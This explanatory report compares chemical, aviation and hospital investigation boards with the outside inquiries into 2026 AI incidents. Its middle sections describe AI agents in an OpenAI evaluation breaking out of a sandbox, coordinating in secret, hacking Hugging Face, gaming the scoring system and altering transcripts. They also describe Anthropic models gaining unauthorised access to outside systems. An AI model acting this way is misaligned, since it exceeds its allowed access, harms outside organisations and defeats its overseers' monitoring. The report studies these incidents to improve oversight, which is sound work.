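# Independent investigation of serious AI incidents: lessons from chemical and hospital safety boards

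## What is an independent safety investigation?

An independent safety investigation examines an accident or a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not) to explain the event and prevent a repeat. The investigators do not decide who is guilty or who must pay. They work for a permanent investigation body that neither runs nor regulates the activity. Aviation has had such bodies the longest. The United States later set one up for chemical accidents, and England set one up for hospitals. There are now proposals for a body to investigate AI incidents, meaning events in which the development, testing or use of an AI system caused harm.

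Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, reduce the work to three questions: what happened, why, and what has to change to stop it happening again. For air accidents the restriction to these questions is a matter of international rules. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, prevention is the sole objective of an investigation, and any proceedings about blame or liability have to run separately, according to ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015). (ICAO is the United Nations agency for aviation.)

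An independent safety investigation produces a set of findings and a set of safety recommendations. On 29 January 2025, for example, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, finished its investigation a year later, and its chairwoman presented the analysis to Congress in Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The first fifteen findings mostly rule out possible causes: both crews were qualified and probably rested, the aircraft were sound, the weather was good, and the control tower had enough staff. The sixteenth concerns the controller who was handling helicopters and airplanes at once. Investigators noted that the controller had lost track of two aircraft, but they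 also asked why one person had both jobs. They concluded that keeping the two positions combined all evening had increased the controller's workload and worsened their performance.

The Board then issued 50 new recommendations, each with a named recipient. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* addresses 33 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates flying and runs air traffic control, and eight to the Army.

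None of these recipients has to follow the NTSB's recommendations. The NTSB cannot fine anyone, and FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* reproduces the federal regulation that describes its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties". The agency relies on persuasion, apparently with some success. Its *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) states that 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed were implemented. This figure is the Board's own count, excludes recommendations that are still open, and does not show how many accidents the changes prevented. Homendy admits in the same report that an agency's effect is hard to quantify when it measures success by what does not occur.

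The term "no blame" can also mislead newcomers. The NTSB's causal statements often use the word "failure", usually after an organisation's name, and those organisations no doubt read them as criticism. But the Board does not rule on anyone's legal rights or duties.

### One event, five inquiries

An invented case can illustrate how an independent safety investigation differs from other kinds of inquiry. A hospital uses an AI tool that suggests drug doses. One Saturday night the tool recommends a full dose of a blood thinner for a patient whose failing kidneys will clear the drug far too slowly. A junior doctor accepts the suggestion, and the patient has a bleed in the brain and survives with lasting damage. The latest kidney result was in a laboratory system that the tool had stopped reading after a software update. A few months earlier, with the tool in place, the hospital had dropped its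 weekend pharmacist check.

Police and prosecutors would ask whether anyone had committed a crime. They would probably focus on the doctor and perhaps a manager. If the evidence fell short of the criminal standard, they would close the case, and whatever they had learned about the update would stay in the file.

In a damages suit, the patient's lawyers would try to show that the hospital or the tool's vendor breached a duty of care it owed the patient, and then how much compensation the injury warrants. Every defendant has a reason to volunteer as little information as possible. A settlement may end the case before anyone publicly explains why the tool stopped receiving kidney results.

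A regulator's inspectors would start from the rules in force. If no rule required a pharmacist at weekends or a new test of the tool after each update, the inspectors would find no violation, and they might leave the two conditions that mattered most out of their report. When American senators designed the US Chemical Safety Board, their committee complained in the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History* that agencies which both write rules and investigate accidents tend to look for violations "almost to the exclusion of other contributing factors".

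The vendor's own review would likely be the quickest of the five, and its engineers might find and repair the broken link within days. Most routine learning from accidents comes from reviews of this kind. But Winfield and colleagues point out that they typically look for sources of risk inside one organisation. The vendor's engineers cannot see the pharmacists' rota, and the hospital's reviewers cannot see the update or the other hospitals that received it. Who conducts the review also matters. InSight+'s *independent investigation needed into hospital failures* reports that in Australia, people from the same health service generally examine a serious, preventable incident in one of its hospitals.

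Safety investigators would want all of this in one account. They would ask why the tool gave a dose when the kidney result was missing, why nobody's testing caught the fault in the update, and why the hospital believed the software could stand in for a pharmacist. They would also ask whether the regulator's approval covered the current tool or only the one the vendor first sold, and which other hospitals were running the same version as this one. Their recommendations might go to the vendor, the hospital and the regulator together.

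An independent safety investigation of a hospital incident would not compensate the patient or discipline anyone, so other inquiries would still be needed. *How we investigate*, published by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), rules out apportioning blame or liability, or deciding whether a regulator should act against an individual. The purpose of an investigation is instead, as a Senate committee wrote in 1989, to provide a "remedy for the community as a whole".

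A government can set up a special public inquiry after a disaster, and such inquiries look across organisations. But they are too slow and expensive to use routinely. *How can specialist investigation agencies inform system-wide learning for patient safety*, a 2024 study of England's hospital investigators, gives this as one of the arguments for a permanent body.

### Why the investigator is not the regulator

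Winfield and colleagues date the first national agency for investigating air accidents to 1915. In the United States, Congress gave the task to the Department of Commerce in 1926, moved it to the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940, and moved it again to the new NTSB in 1967. The NTSB was formally independent but sat inside the Department of Transportation, as did the FAA, so its investigators repeatedly had to judge their own department's work.

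The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974) reprints correspondence about political pressure on the Board in 1973. William Haley, a member of the Board, wrote to two senators that the chairman had passed on a message from a department official that the Board was to avoid public criticism of the FAA, and that any Republican member who voted to raise the question of the Board's independence in its annual report would "be disciplined". Another member, Francis McAdams, had heard much the same from colleagues. Both men added that they knew of no interference with an accident report, so on this evidence the pressure extended to the Board's public statements about the regulator but not to its findings on particular crashes. The committee still considered this serious. It held that the appearance of independence matters as much as the reality, because people who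 see the Board as an arm of the department will not believe its conclusions.

Congress removed the Board from the department entirely. It explained in the statute that investigators must draw conclusions that may be "critical of or adverse to" other government agencies, and that no agency can do this properly unless it is totally separate from the others (U.S. Congress, 1975).

The same reason is given each time someone applies the model to a new field. For chemicals, senators in 1989 doubted that a rule-maker would readily admit that its own rules had been too weak to prevent an accident. They also hoped that making the Environmental Protection Agency answer each of the new board's recommendations in public would push it to regulate when it otherwise might not. The Chemical Safety Board began work in January 1998, CSB records show. For English hospitals, the safety researcher Carl Macrae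 drew on aviation in *The NHS needs a new approach to addressing risks*, arguing that the air investigator's strength lies in not being a regulator and so having no stake in the current system. The British government later planned to abolish the hospital body and move its functions into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England. It dropped the plan only in October 2026, as Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reported.

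The Washington collision suggests that this worry is realistic. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its statement of probable cause with the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not reviewed such routes regularly, and had not acted on earlier recommendations about collision risk. When a Boeing 737 lost a door plug over Oregon in January 2024, the Board attributed the accident mainly to Boeing and named the FAA's weak oversight as a contributing factor, a condition that makes an event more likely or worse without being its only cause. If the FAA had investigated these accidents, its staff would have had to report their own employer's failures, though two cases can't show how often such a conflict would arise.

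### What AI has had instead

The best-known attempt to copy aviation in AI is a catalogue called the AI Incident Database. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced it and took the NTSB's accident database as one of two models. The AI database resembles the NTSB's mostly in its search page. Entries in the aviation database are backed by flight data and an expert investigation, while entries in McGregor's consist of documents from the popular, trade and academic press, which the editors group under one incident number. The project deliberately offers no analysis of its own because its sponsors in industry and civil society disagreed too much to settle on one.

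By March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) agree with earlier critics that press coverage rarely contains enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same mistake. To fill this gap, the editors began inviting the companies involved to respond officially, but only 5.8% of the incidents added since then have a response. An entry also does not establish that harm occurred, because the database defines an incident to include an "alleged" harm or near harm.

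After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Macrae used public documents to identify 24 separate sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural. He could do this because the event counted as a transport accident and official investigators had published their findings. When nobody has investigated an incident, a catalogue can record only what the news reported. It can still show which kinds of harm recur, which would help an investigation body choose its cases. The invented dosing case would get an entry if a journalist heard about it, and the entry would probably record that an AI tool was involved and a patient was hurt.

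### What an AI investigator would have to examine

The evidence in an AI incident looks different from a burnt-out reactor. A tool like the one in the hospital is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text or other data and returns text, numbers or instructions. The developer, the company that makes the model, produces its behaviour by training rather than writing it line by line. In training, software runs the model on enormous numbers of examples, or lets it attempt tasks and scores the attempts, and each time adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to improve its outputs. An investigator therefore can't open the program and look for the line that set the dose.

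The dosing tool answers one question at a time. An AI agent is a model that uses other software to carry out tasks with many steps. An agent on the same ward might look up the patient's record, run a calculation, enter the prescription and message the nurse. A transcript is the record of one agent's run and the closest thing AI has to a cockpit voice recorder. It contains the agent's actions and, if the developer keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote out along the way.

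Developers test their models in evaluations, which are sets of tasks or staged situations that show what a model can do and how it behaves. They often run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where the agent is not supposed to be able to reach any outside system. Things can go wrong there before any customer has used the model. They can also go wrong in internal deployment, when a developer's own staff use a model for real work, sometimes months before its release and sometimes without any release. Unlike an explosion at a chemical plant, which neighbours would notice, an incident in a sandbox or in internal deployment may have no witness outside the company.

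To investigate serious AI incidents the way the NTSB investigates crashes, a government would have to decide whether investigators can demand transcripts, test the model and question staff, or must rely on what the developer chooses to hand over. It would also need methods for finding out why an incident happened, since a record of what a model did does not by itself explain why, and the explanation may involve the developer, the vendor and the hospital as well as the model. Finally, it would have to make investigators independent of developers, who hold most of the evidence and much of the expertise, and of the regulators and ministers whose own decisions may be among the causes.

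## What happened when outsiders investigated a major AI incident in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with an evaluation called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. About 1,200 agents found a way to message one another, and some reached the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 700 that then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Many had received tasks with no solution, and their written reasoning suggests that they were mostly looking for clues to how OpenAI would score them. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13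 July and lists four private code repositories among the agents' downloads. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

Eight days after that, OpenAI let three outside investigators into its offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models and assesses their risks. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and was working for METR under contract. They spent six days there over three visits and published on 26 August. The NTSB, by comparison, took a year to investigate the Washington collision.

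### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, and whether they were in use or only under test; what instructions the agents had; what the agents did, and in what order; how they reasoned; whether they tried to conceal what they were doing; whether they worked together; and whether the evaluation itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question.

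The first six resemble questions in a general framework for such investigations that METR had published a day earlier. The parties left out three topics from that framework: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and might be corrected. They also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

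This remit is narrow for a safety investigation. None of the seven questions covers why people at OpenAI set up, supervised or continued the tests as they did. Air accident investigators working under the same terms could describe what the pilots did and said, and ask whether the route was hard, but they could not examine the control tower.

OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to an internal software service on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts supported the end date. Checking the start date was out of scope, and nearly everything the investigators read came from 7 July or later.

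OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators kept the right to outline the scope and terms, and to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. They reported no such removal. Their private version contained over 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty. Some of the others appear only in paraphrase, so readers cannot check the original wording. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone.

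METR took no payment, which is its standard policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators needed that much computing to get through the material. The arrangement meant OpenAI supplied their main tool and controlled how fast it ran. Over the three visits, the company raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text). A public body could have paid for its own computing, but it would still have had to decide whose model may read one developer's confidential records.

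### How the findings changed as more data arrived

By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The investigators also could not run the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not access it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not replay a moment from the incident with one detail changed to see whether the model would act differently. They had only the record of what it had done and written.

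The original plan was for a single two-day visit. The investigators started on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the messages. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them roughly 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of messages. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they wrote that they could not reach confident conclusions because they did not know enough about how OpenAI had assembled the datasets or what was missing.

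OpenAI invited the outside investigators back. Before the second visit, they sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for a broader set of data and offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gap in what they published. OpenAI chose to proceed without the broader data, saying it would need substantial extra time to reconstruct the full record.

During that visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators measured the gap by drawing 100 messages at random, picking out the 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searching their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agents for only three of the 15. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the investigators' transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On 12 August, it sent them that result and invited them back for a more complete set of transcripts.

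This check may have been the most useful thing the investigators did, because a number that a company's own staff have reproduced is harder for it to ignore than a report's warning that the data may be incomplete.

On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had found the transcripts with a simple search for any agent that used the main message channel. The investigators repeated their test and this time traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and most of the other seven to a likely author. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the channel.

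Much of the investigators' account changed once they had nearly complete transcripts. They had taken a label that recurred in the messages for a phase of some larger project, but it was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others and was one of the main coordinators. After their second visit, the investigators had still been very unsure how sophisticated the cooperation was. Now they could see which agents had written and read each message, and could work out that the attack on Hugging Face had grown out of large joint projects to deceive the evaluation's scoring system. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of events "shifted greatly during our last time on premises".

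The way OpenAI chose the earlier transcripts probably explains part of the shift. It had searched for signs of the steps in the intrusion, and a sample chosen that way shows the attack in detail but tends to miss the days of other activity that led up to it. OpenAI may well not have intended to steer anyone, since a security team hunting an intruder would search the same way. But safety investigators want to see the events before the harm at least as much as the harm itself, and in this case they saw most of those earlier events only because OpenAI twice extended a two-day visit.

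If OpenAI was right about the time it needed, a legal power to demand the data might not have gotten it to the investigators any sooner. But they, rather than OpenAI, would have decided whether to wait for it. In early August, OpenAI at first chose to go ahead without the fuller data.

### Delegating the reading to a model

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if they averaged only one million each, a person reading full time would need about thirty years to finish them. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, and read selected passages themselves. At first the model's cybersecurity filters interfered with the work, and OpenAI had to provide the model without the filters.

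Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as an assistant, an awkward choice because about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on it. They acknowledge that their analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often did not bring out the most important findings. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

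The investigators also worried that the summaries were slanted, because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, that agent suggested the first might have overstated the problem. They saw no outright lying by their analysis agents, but they are not confident that they would have caught it.

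Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed reached the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different logs. The investigators could not address the discrepancy because they first saw OpenAI's report when both reports were published on the same day.

The investigators argue that they could not have done the work by hand in the time available, and they are right. An official body with fifty staff would also have had to delegate most of the reading to a model. But it could have insisted on a model that had played no part in the incident, or run two unrelated models over the same transcripts and compared their answers.

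### An investigation by invitation

METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and the investigators write in a footnote to the report that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They admit that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stand by their substantive claims.

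Few investigators would publish that, and including it makes the rest of the report easier to trust. But outside readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have read differently. The NTSB could list the FAA first in its statement of probable cause for the Washington collision without depending on the FAA to invite it to investigate the next crash.

In the AI policy publication Transformer, Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with bringing in respected researchers. But they object that the company, which had financial and institutional interests in the outcome, "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw", and would also decide what to do about the findings. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted in Common Dreams, make a similar point: as far as they know, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", and no government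 agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate instead. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists such as METR.

Fortune (2026) had gone further a few weeks earlier, in an article that also covered incidents at another developer. It argued that if the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed the facts or required disclosure. This is slightly too strong for the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, and Hugging Face's own inquiry had found traces of OpenAI's systems. But Hugging Face had no way of learning what had happened inside OpenAI in the preceding weeks.

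The investigators are more positive. They call the exercise a strong precedent and thank OpenAI for involving them during its own inquiry, answering their questions and sharing more data when asked. Their account of the three visits supports this praise. OpenAI could have held them to the original two days, but instead it helped show that its first datasets were inadequate.

The investigators and the critics disagree less than they seem to. The investigators praise OpenAI's conduct, while the critics object that everything depended on it. Cotra, who holds both views, argued in a post reported by Jackson and Ford that the public should not have to rely on companies volunteering to bring in investigators or share data. The precedent is useful mainly as evidence of what outsiders can find out when a developer cooperates, and it offers no help when a developer refuses.

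### What OpenAI's own report covered

OpenAI's technical report draws partly on the outsiders' work and covers much of what the terms had kept from them. It traces the agents' activity back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to a shared internal service. In May, agents began leaving messages for one another there. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the messages and reaching the internet without permission.

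On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the volume of agent activity took the internal service offline, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Engineers rebuilt the service and restricted access. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

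An aviation or chemical investigator would probably treat these facts as central to the case. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and writes that the leaders in charge of incident response did not recognise the significance of the messages at the time. An outside investigator would want to know why they didn't, whether anyone had told the June responders what the other team saw in May, who had the authority to halt an evaluation, and what they would have lost by halting it. OpenAI limited its report to technical lessons and was still reviewing its response processes separately.

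OpenAI could also investigate training, which the outsiders could not. It found that the model probed surrounding systems more and more often during one training run that contributed to the internal research model. In some cases this probing raised the model's score, and training reinforces behavior that scores well. OpenAI also had better figures on the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues relied on an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of its tasks had no intended solution. OpenAI checked its own results and found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. This is good evidence that impossible tasks helped trigger the incident, and only someone with the company's full test history could have produced it.

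Outsiders could have added most by examining the remedies. OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and evaluation runs, and that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in believing it, and Wijk and colleagues could not test the claim because remedies were outside their remit. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI and its lawyers.

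The Senate took up some of the remaining issues. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reported that Josh Hawley, who leads a subcommittee on disaster management, had sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and demanded records of its policies and of how it had dealt with rogue agents. Hawley had already called the decision to continue testing reckless. METR's president testified before the same subcommittee on 30 September and published the evidence as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). A senator's inquiry can direct attention to a company's decisions, but staff have little reason to speak freely about their mistakes if the senator has already judged those decisions.

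### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

On 30 July, the developer Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, announced a plan for an independent review by METR.

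Anthropic discovered another incident while preparing for that review. According to its later assessment, it had found the first three by having a model search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to give to METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

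Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed their targets were part of a simulation. By September its researchers had replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence, which nobody could do for OpenAI's internal model. They concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue the task. Anthropic concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote, and attributes the mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly. First accounts of plane crashes can also be wrong, which is one reason to have someone re-examine the evidence later.

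Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 9 September, is broader than OpenAI's. It covers all four incidents and gives METR access to transcripts from before and after them. Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with the investigators. The work was to last eight weeks at first, and although an extension needs both sides' consent, Anthropic wrote that it intended to give METR "as much time as it deems necessary". METR's access would still depend on a contract that Anthropic chose to sign.

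Anthropic did not say in its announcement how much METR may publish. METR's other work at the company that autumn shows why this matters. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would be able to use internal systems much as staff do. That same month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review altogether, although it removed nothing, and that they expected different terms in future. For its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely and tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the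 grounds that it could help competitors.

These were separate from the incident inquiry, which may have different rules, but they show that a developer can give investigators very wide access and still leave the public unable to check their conclusions. METR had apparently published no findings on the four incidents by early December 2026, about a month after the initial eight weeks would have ended.

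## How does the US Chemical Safety Board investigate?

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) can start an investigation without anyone's agreement, whereas METR's investigators worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on terms each company had accepted. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to give the Board's investigators the right to enter any property where an accidental chemical release has caused a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage.

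### What the Board can demand

The statute, reprinted in the Chemical Safety Board's *Legislative Authority*, requires investigators to show their credentials and a written notice before they enter a site. They may then inspect records, equipment and controls, take samples, and "do all things therein necessary for a proper investigation". The Board can put witnesses under oath and subpoena testimony and documents. It can also order anyone who makes, processes, handles or stores extremely hazardous substances to answer written questions by a deadline. If a company ignores a request, the Board can enforce it as if it came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

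Information the Board collects is public by default. To keep something confidential, a company has to convince the Board that publishing it would probably do substantial harm to the company's competitive position. OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to keep confidential.

The Board cannot fine companies or write safety rules, and the only regulations it can impose on industry concern accident reporting. The head of the EPA and the Secretary of Labor, who oversees workplace safety regulation through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), must respond to its recommendations in writing within 180 days, saying whether they will act and giving reasons for any refusal. The statute does not require companies, trade associations or unions to respond. Congress also barred federal agencies and courts from reviewing the Board's reports, and barred litigants from using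 its findings in damages suits.

A regulator can meet the deadline and still do little. In July 2013 the Board held a public meeting about recommendations that OSHA had not carried out. The Pump Handle's *Preventable deaths and unacceptable progress* (2013) reported that the Board criticised OSHA's progress but acknowledged the obstacles it faced.

The Board does this work on a small budget. It had $14.4 million in fiscal 2025 and 42 full-time staff at the end of that year, according to its *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026). AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, puts the fiscal 2026 budget at $14 million, and the White House has proposed no funding for 2027. The computing that METR used at OpenAI would have cost almost 3% of the Board's annual budget.

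### From the site to the vote

The Board tries to get investigators to a site quickly. They reached Texas City the morning after a refinery exploded there in 2005. In May 2026, one day after a chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Washington State (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*), the Board announced that it was sending a team.

Clean-up crews and weather can destroy physical evidence within days. The statute has no separate clause requiring the owner to leave the wreckage alone, but the Board's power to do everything "necessary for a proper investigation" may well allow it to order this. The Board also has to share the site with firefighters, other agencies and the company's own engineers. *Recommendations for Establishing Process Safety Investigation Boards* (2014), a white paper from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers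 (AIChE), advises countries that want a similar board to agree on site access with the other agencies before an accident happens.

The Chemical Safety Board says its team begins with detailed interviews and a search for documents, including safety records, inventories and operating procedures. It sends chemical samples and equipment to independent laboratories. At Texas City, the investigators interviewed 370 witnesses, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and tested the instruments that had misled the operators. They brought in outside specialists in blast damage, vapour clouds, distillation and human factors (the study of how working conditions affect what people do).

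The investigators then build a timeline and a logic tree. The tree starts from the harmful event and branches into the conditions that produced it, and then into the causes of those conditions. The investigators look for evidence for or against each branch. At Texas City, they considered whether distraction had contributed and concluded that it had not. This method is a form of root-cause analysis, a family of methods that work backwards from an event to the underlying causes whose removal should prevent a recurrence. The Board expects to find most root causes in how a company manages safety.

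While drafting, staff consult the Board's members and may talk to plant managers, workers and unions. The members then vote on the report, either in writing or at a public meeting. Congress provided for five members, but since July 2025 there have been only two. If they disagree, the vote is tied and the Board takes no action, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026). If only one member remained, that member could approve the budget but not an investigation report.

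The Board also makes videos that retell accidents, because few people will read a report as long as the 335-page one on Texas City. By September 2025, the 42-person agency had 101 videos on YouTube, with more than 70 million views in total.

Staff then follow each recommendation, sometimes for decades. The Board votes on its status, using the categories in the Chemical Safety Board's *What are CSB recommendations?* An "open" recommendation can be awaiting a response, on course for acceptable action, or stuck because the recipient disagrees or has not replied within 270 days. The Board closes a recommendation when the recipient has done what it asked or found an acceptable alternative. It also closes one when the plant no longer exists, when the recipient's objection turns out to be right, or when further argument seems hopeless. In October 2020, for instance, the Board closed four recommendations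 to a company that had suffered a fatal dust explosion, all with the status "Unacceptable Action/No Response Received".

### Texas City, 2005

On the morning of 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a unit that made ingredients for high-octane petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre distillation tower for more than three hours while the valve that should have let liquid out stayed closed. The tower normally held about two metres of liquid. By about 1 p.m. it held 48 metres, but the control system showed 2.4 metres and a falling level.

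The liquid spilled over into a pipe that ran from the top of the tower down its side to three relief valves. As the pipe filled, the pressure at the bottom roughly tripled, and the valves opened for six minutes. They discharged into a drum with a tall stack open to the air, a design the refinery had first installed in the 1950s. The drum overflowed too, and about 29,000 litres shot out of the stack in just under two minutes. The liquid evaporated into a flammable cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

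The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 37 metres from the drum. Officials told 43,000 people to stay indoors.

BP published its own findings that December. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reported that the company named four critical factors, including its staff's failure to follow procedures. BP's investigators wrote that it was unclear why people who knew of the trouble had not warned the workers nearby. They also looked beyond the operators and described poor communication, weak oversight and a workforce with little trust or motivation, but they said less about why the refinery had developed these problems.

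The Board's staff agreed that an operator had closed the valve, contrary to the start-up procedure, and tried to work out why this had made sense to him. The Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that he believed he had instructions not to send liquid to the storage tanks, which were nearly full. The instruction had come by telephone, nobody had logged it, and BP had no rules for handing over between shifts. The refinery had calibrated the tower's level gauge from data sheets that it had probably not updated since 1975. One high-level alarm had sounded early that morning, but a second failed. The control panel did not show the flows into and out of the tower on the same screen, so the operator could not easily see that the tower was filling.

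Investigators also examined five years of computer records from earlier start-ups. In almost all of those since 2000, the tower had contained far too much liquid. Operators usually ran it that way on purpose, because a loss of flow could damage a connected furnace. BP had investigated none of these start-ups. The records probably did more than any interview to shift the explanation away from one crew, because they showed that it had started the unit much as other crews did. The Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* already listed the abnormal start-ups in October 2005, along with the trailers and the faulty instruments.

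The operators were also probably exhausted, because they had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Investigators assessed their fatigue using a method borrowed from the NTSB. They thought fatigue could explain why the operators focused on one falling number and missed other signs.

The Board then examined BP's management in London. It modelled this part of the inquiry on the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which found that NASA's culture and structure were as responsible as the foam that struck the wing. Soon after BP took over the refinery in 1999, its chief executive ordered refineries to cut fixed spending by 25%. Texas City cut the number of control-board operators in the area from two to one, and in 2003 it gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. It also cut its central training staff from 28 to eight. A BP hazard review recommended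 a second operator for start-ups, but the refinery never provided one.

The Board had better evidence for some of these links than for others. It determined that a flare, which burns off such releases safely, would have prevented the accident or greatly reduced its severity. BP's engineers had proposed connecting one in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option, which ties a spending decision directly to the deaths. It is harder to show that a second operator, or a rested one, would have opened the valve in time despite the false gauge reading.

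Twenty-three workers had died at the Texas City refinery in the 30 years before the explosion, and BP's executives had received warnings about safety there. An internal report in 2002 attributed the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance spending, and the site's safety plan for 2005 listed "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months" as a key risk. But the executives judged safety largely by the rate of personal injuries, which was low. That rate mostly reflects incidents such as falls and vehicle accidents, so it can improve even while a refinery's pipes corrode.

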